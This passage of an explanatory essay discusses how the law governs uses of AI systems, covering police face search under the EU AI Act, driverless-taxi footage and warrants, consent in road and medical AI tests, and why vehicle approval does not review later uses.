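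A certified system can still be used unlawfully, for example to record who attends a peaceful march. Certification shows that the product meets the Act's requirements, which don't include having a good reason for each search. The impact assessment comes closer to addressing whether a use is justified, but the police force that wants to use the system also judges whether its risks are acceptable. The force must send the results to the market surveillance authority but doesn't need its approval, so only authorisation leaves the decision to someone other than the force.

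### Footage from driverless cars

A driverless taxi films the people around it so that it can avoid them, but the recordings can also be used for other purposes. Waymo's November 2026 recall over closed freeway lanes covered 4,488 vehicles. If each passes 2,000 people a day, the fleet would film nearly nine million passers-by daily, counting some more than once. That would be almost three times as many faces as London's police scanned in a year. Police who obtain the footage could compare these faces with a watchlist, although the taxis themselves don't.

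In 2023 Bloomberg found nine search warrants for footage from Waymo and Cruise cars in San Francisco and Maricopa County, Arizona. A warrant for two minutes of footage around a shooting seems easy to justify, since it resembles a request for a shop's security recording. A request for every face the fleet passed near a demonstration would raise the same problem as the 20,000 stored names. The company would have recorded the faces for safety reasons, without anyone asking whether the police needed them.

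Safety and privacy conflict over what recordings to keep. Developers need recordings of near misses to correct the software, and investigators need recordings after a crash. Deleting everything within an hour would protect passers-by but destroy that evidence. Blurring faces would help protect privacy, but it could hide where a pedestrian was looking, which may help predict whether she will step into the road. A company could keep short clips of unusual events and delete the rest, but it would first have to decide what counts as unusual.

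### Consent on the road and in hospital

Pedestrians and other drivers become part of a driverless taxi's test by using the street, whereas passengers accept the company's terms. The woman whom Uber's test car killed in Tempe had not agreed to take part in a test, unlike the 900 people in the trial of the eye-disease program IDx-DR.

It is impossible to ask every pedestrian to consent to the risk from driverless cars, and pedestrians aren't asked to consent to the risk from learner drivers either. Public permission has to replace individual consent, but people can disagree about which public should give it. In August 2023, California's regulators allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, despite objections from city officials. The state had the legal power to decide, even though the people who bore the risk lived in the city.

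In medical research, an independent ethics committee usually decides when researchers can proceed without individual consent. Road tests have no general equivalent. Such a committee could ask whether a company needs public roads for a particular test and when the test should stop, although it would need engineers to judge the answers.

Medical records raise a different problem because patients provide them to get treatment. London's Royal Free hospital trust gave the AI company DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app that warns doctors of kidney injury. In 2017 the ICO found that the trust had broken data protection law, partly because patients would not have expected this use of their records. This finding did not depend on whether the app was safe.

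A later claim for damages on behalf of all the patients failed. Because it covered everyone, it could rely only on harm that every patient had suffered, and some patients' harm might have been trivial. As in Bridges, courts find it hard to recognise a small intrusion on many people.

Strict privacy rules can also make medical AI less safe. A program that reads scans needs images from many hospitals and kinds of patients. If patients in one group refuse to share their scans more often than others do, the program may miss more disease in that group.

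### Why vehicle approval rarely asks

Vehicle authorities assume that people may drive. They check whether a new car is safe enough, not whether the journey is worth making or whether a bus would serve the city better. The buyer or passenger decides whether the car is worth the price. In the EU, an approval also lets a manufacturer sell the car in other member states. This would be difficult if each state could refuse a car because it saw no need for it.

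The law treats police face searches differently because the police use state power against people who have not chosen to be searched. They must justify interfering with those people's rights, whereas a carmaker selling a legal product doesn't have to. Medical regulators are somewhere in between. They weigh a device's benefits against its risks, but usually for the patients who will use it rather than for society.

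Separating safety approval from decisions about how a system is used lets engineers stick to technical questions. A vehicle authority would have little expertise in deciding how a city should use its streets. Other bodies sometimes consider such questions, as when a German regional authority approves the area where a driverless car may operate. But there may be nobody responsible for reviewing a use that arises after approval. If a company added face search to its taxis' cameras, the vehicle authority could approve the update because it didn't change how the cars drove.
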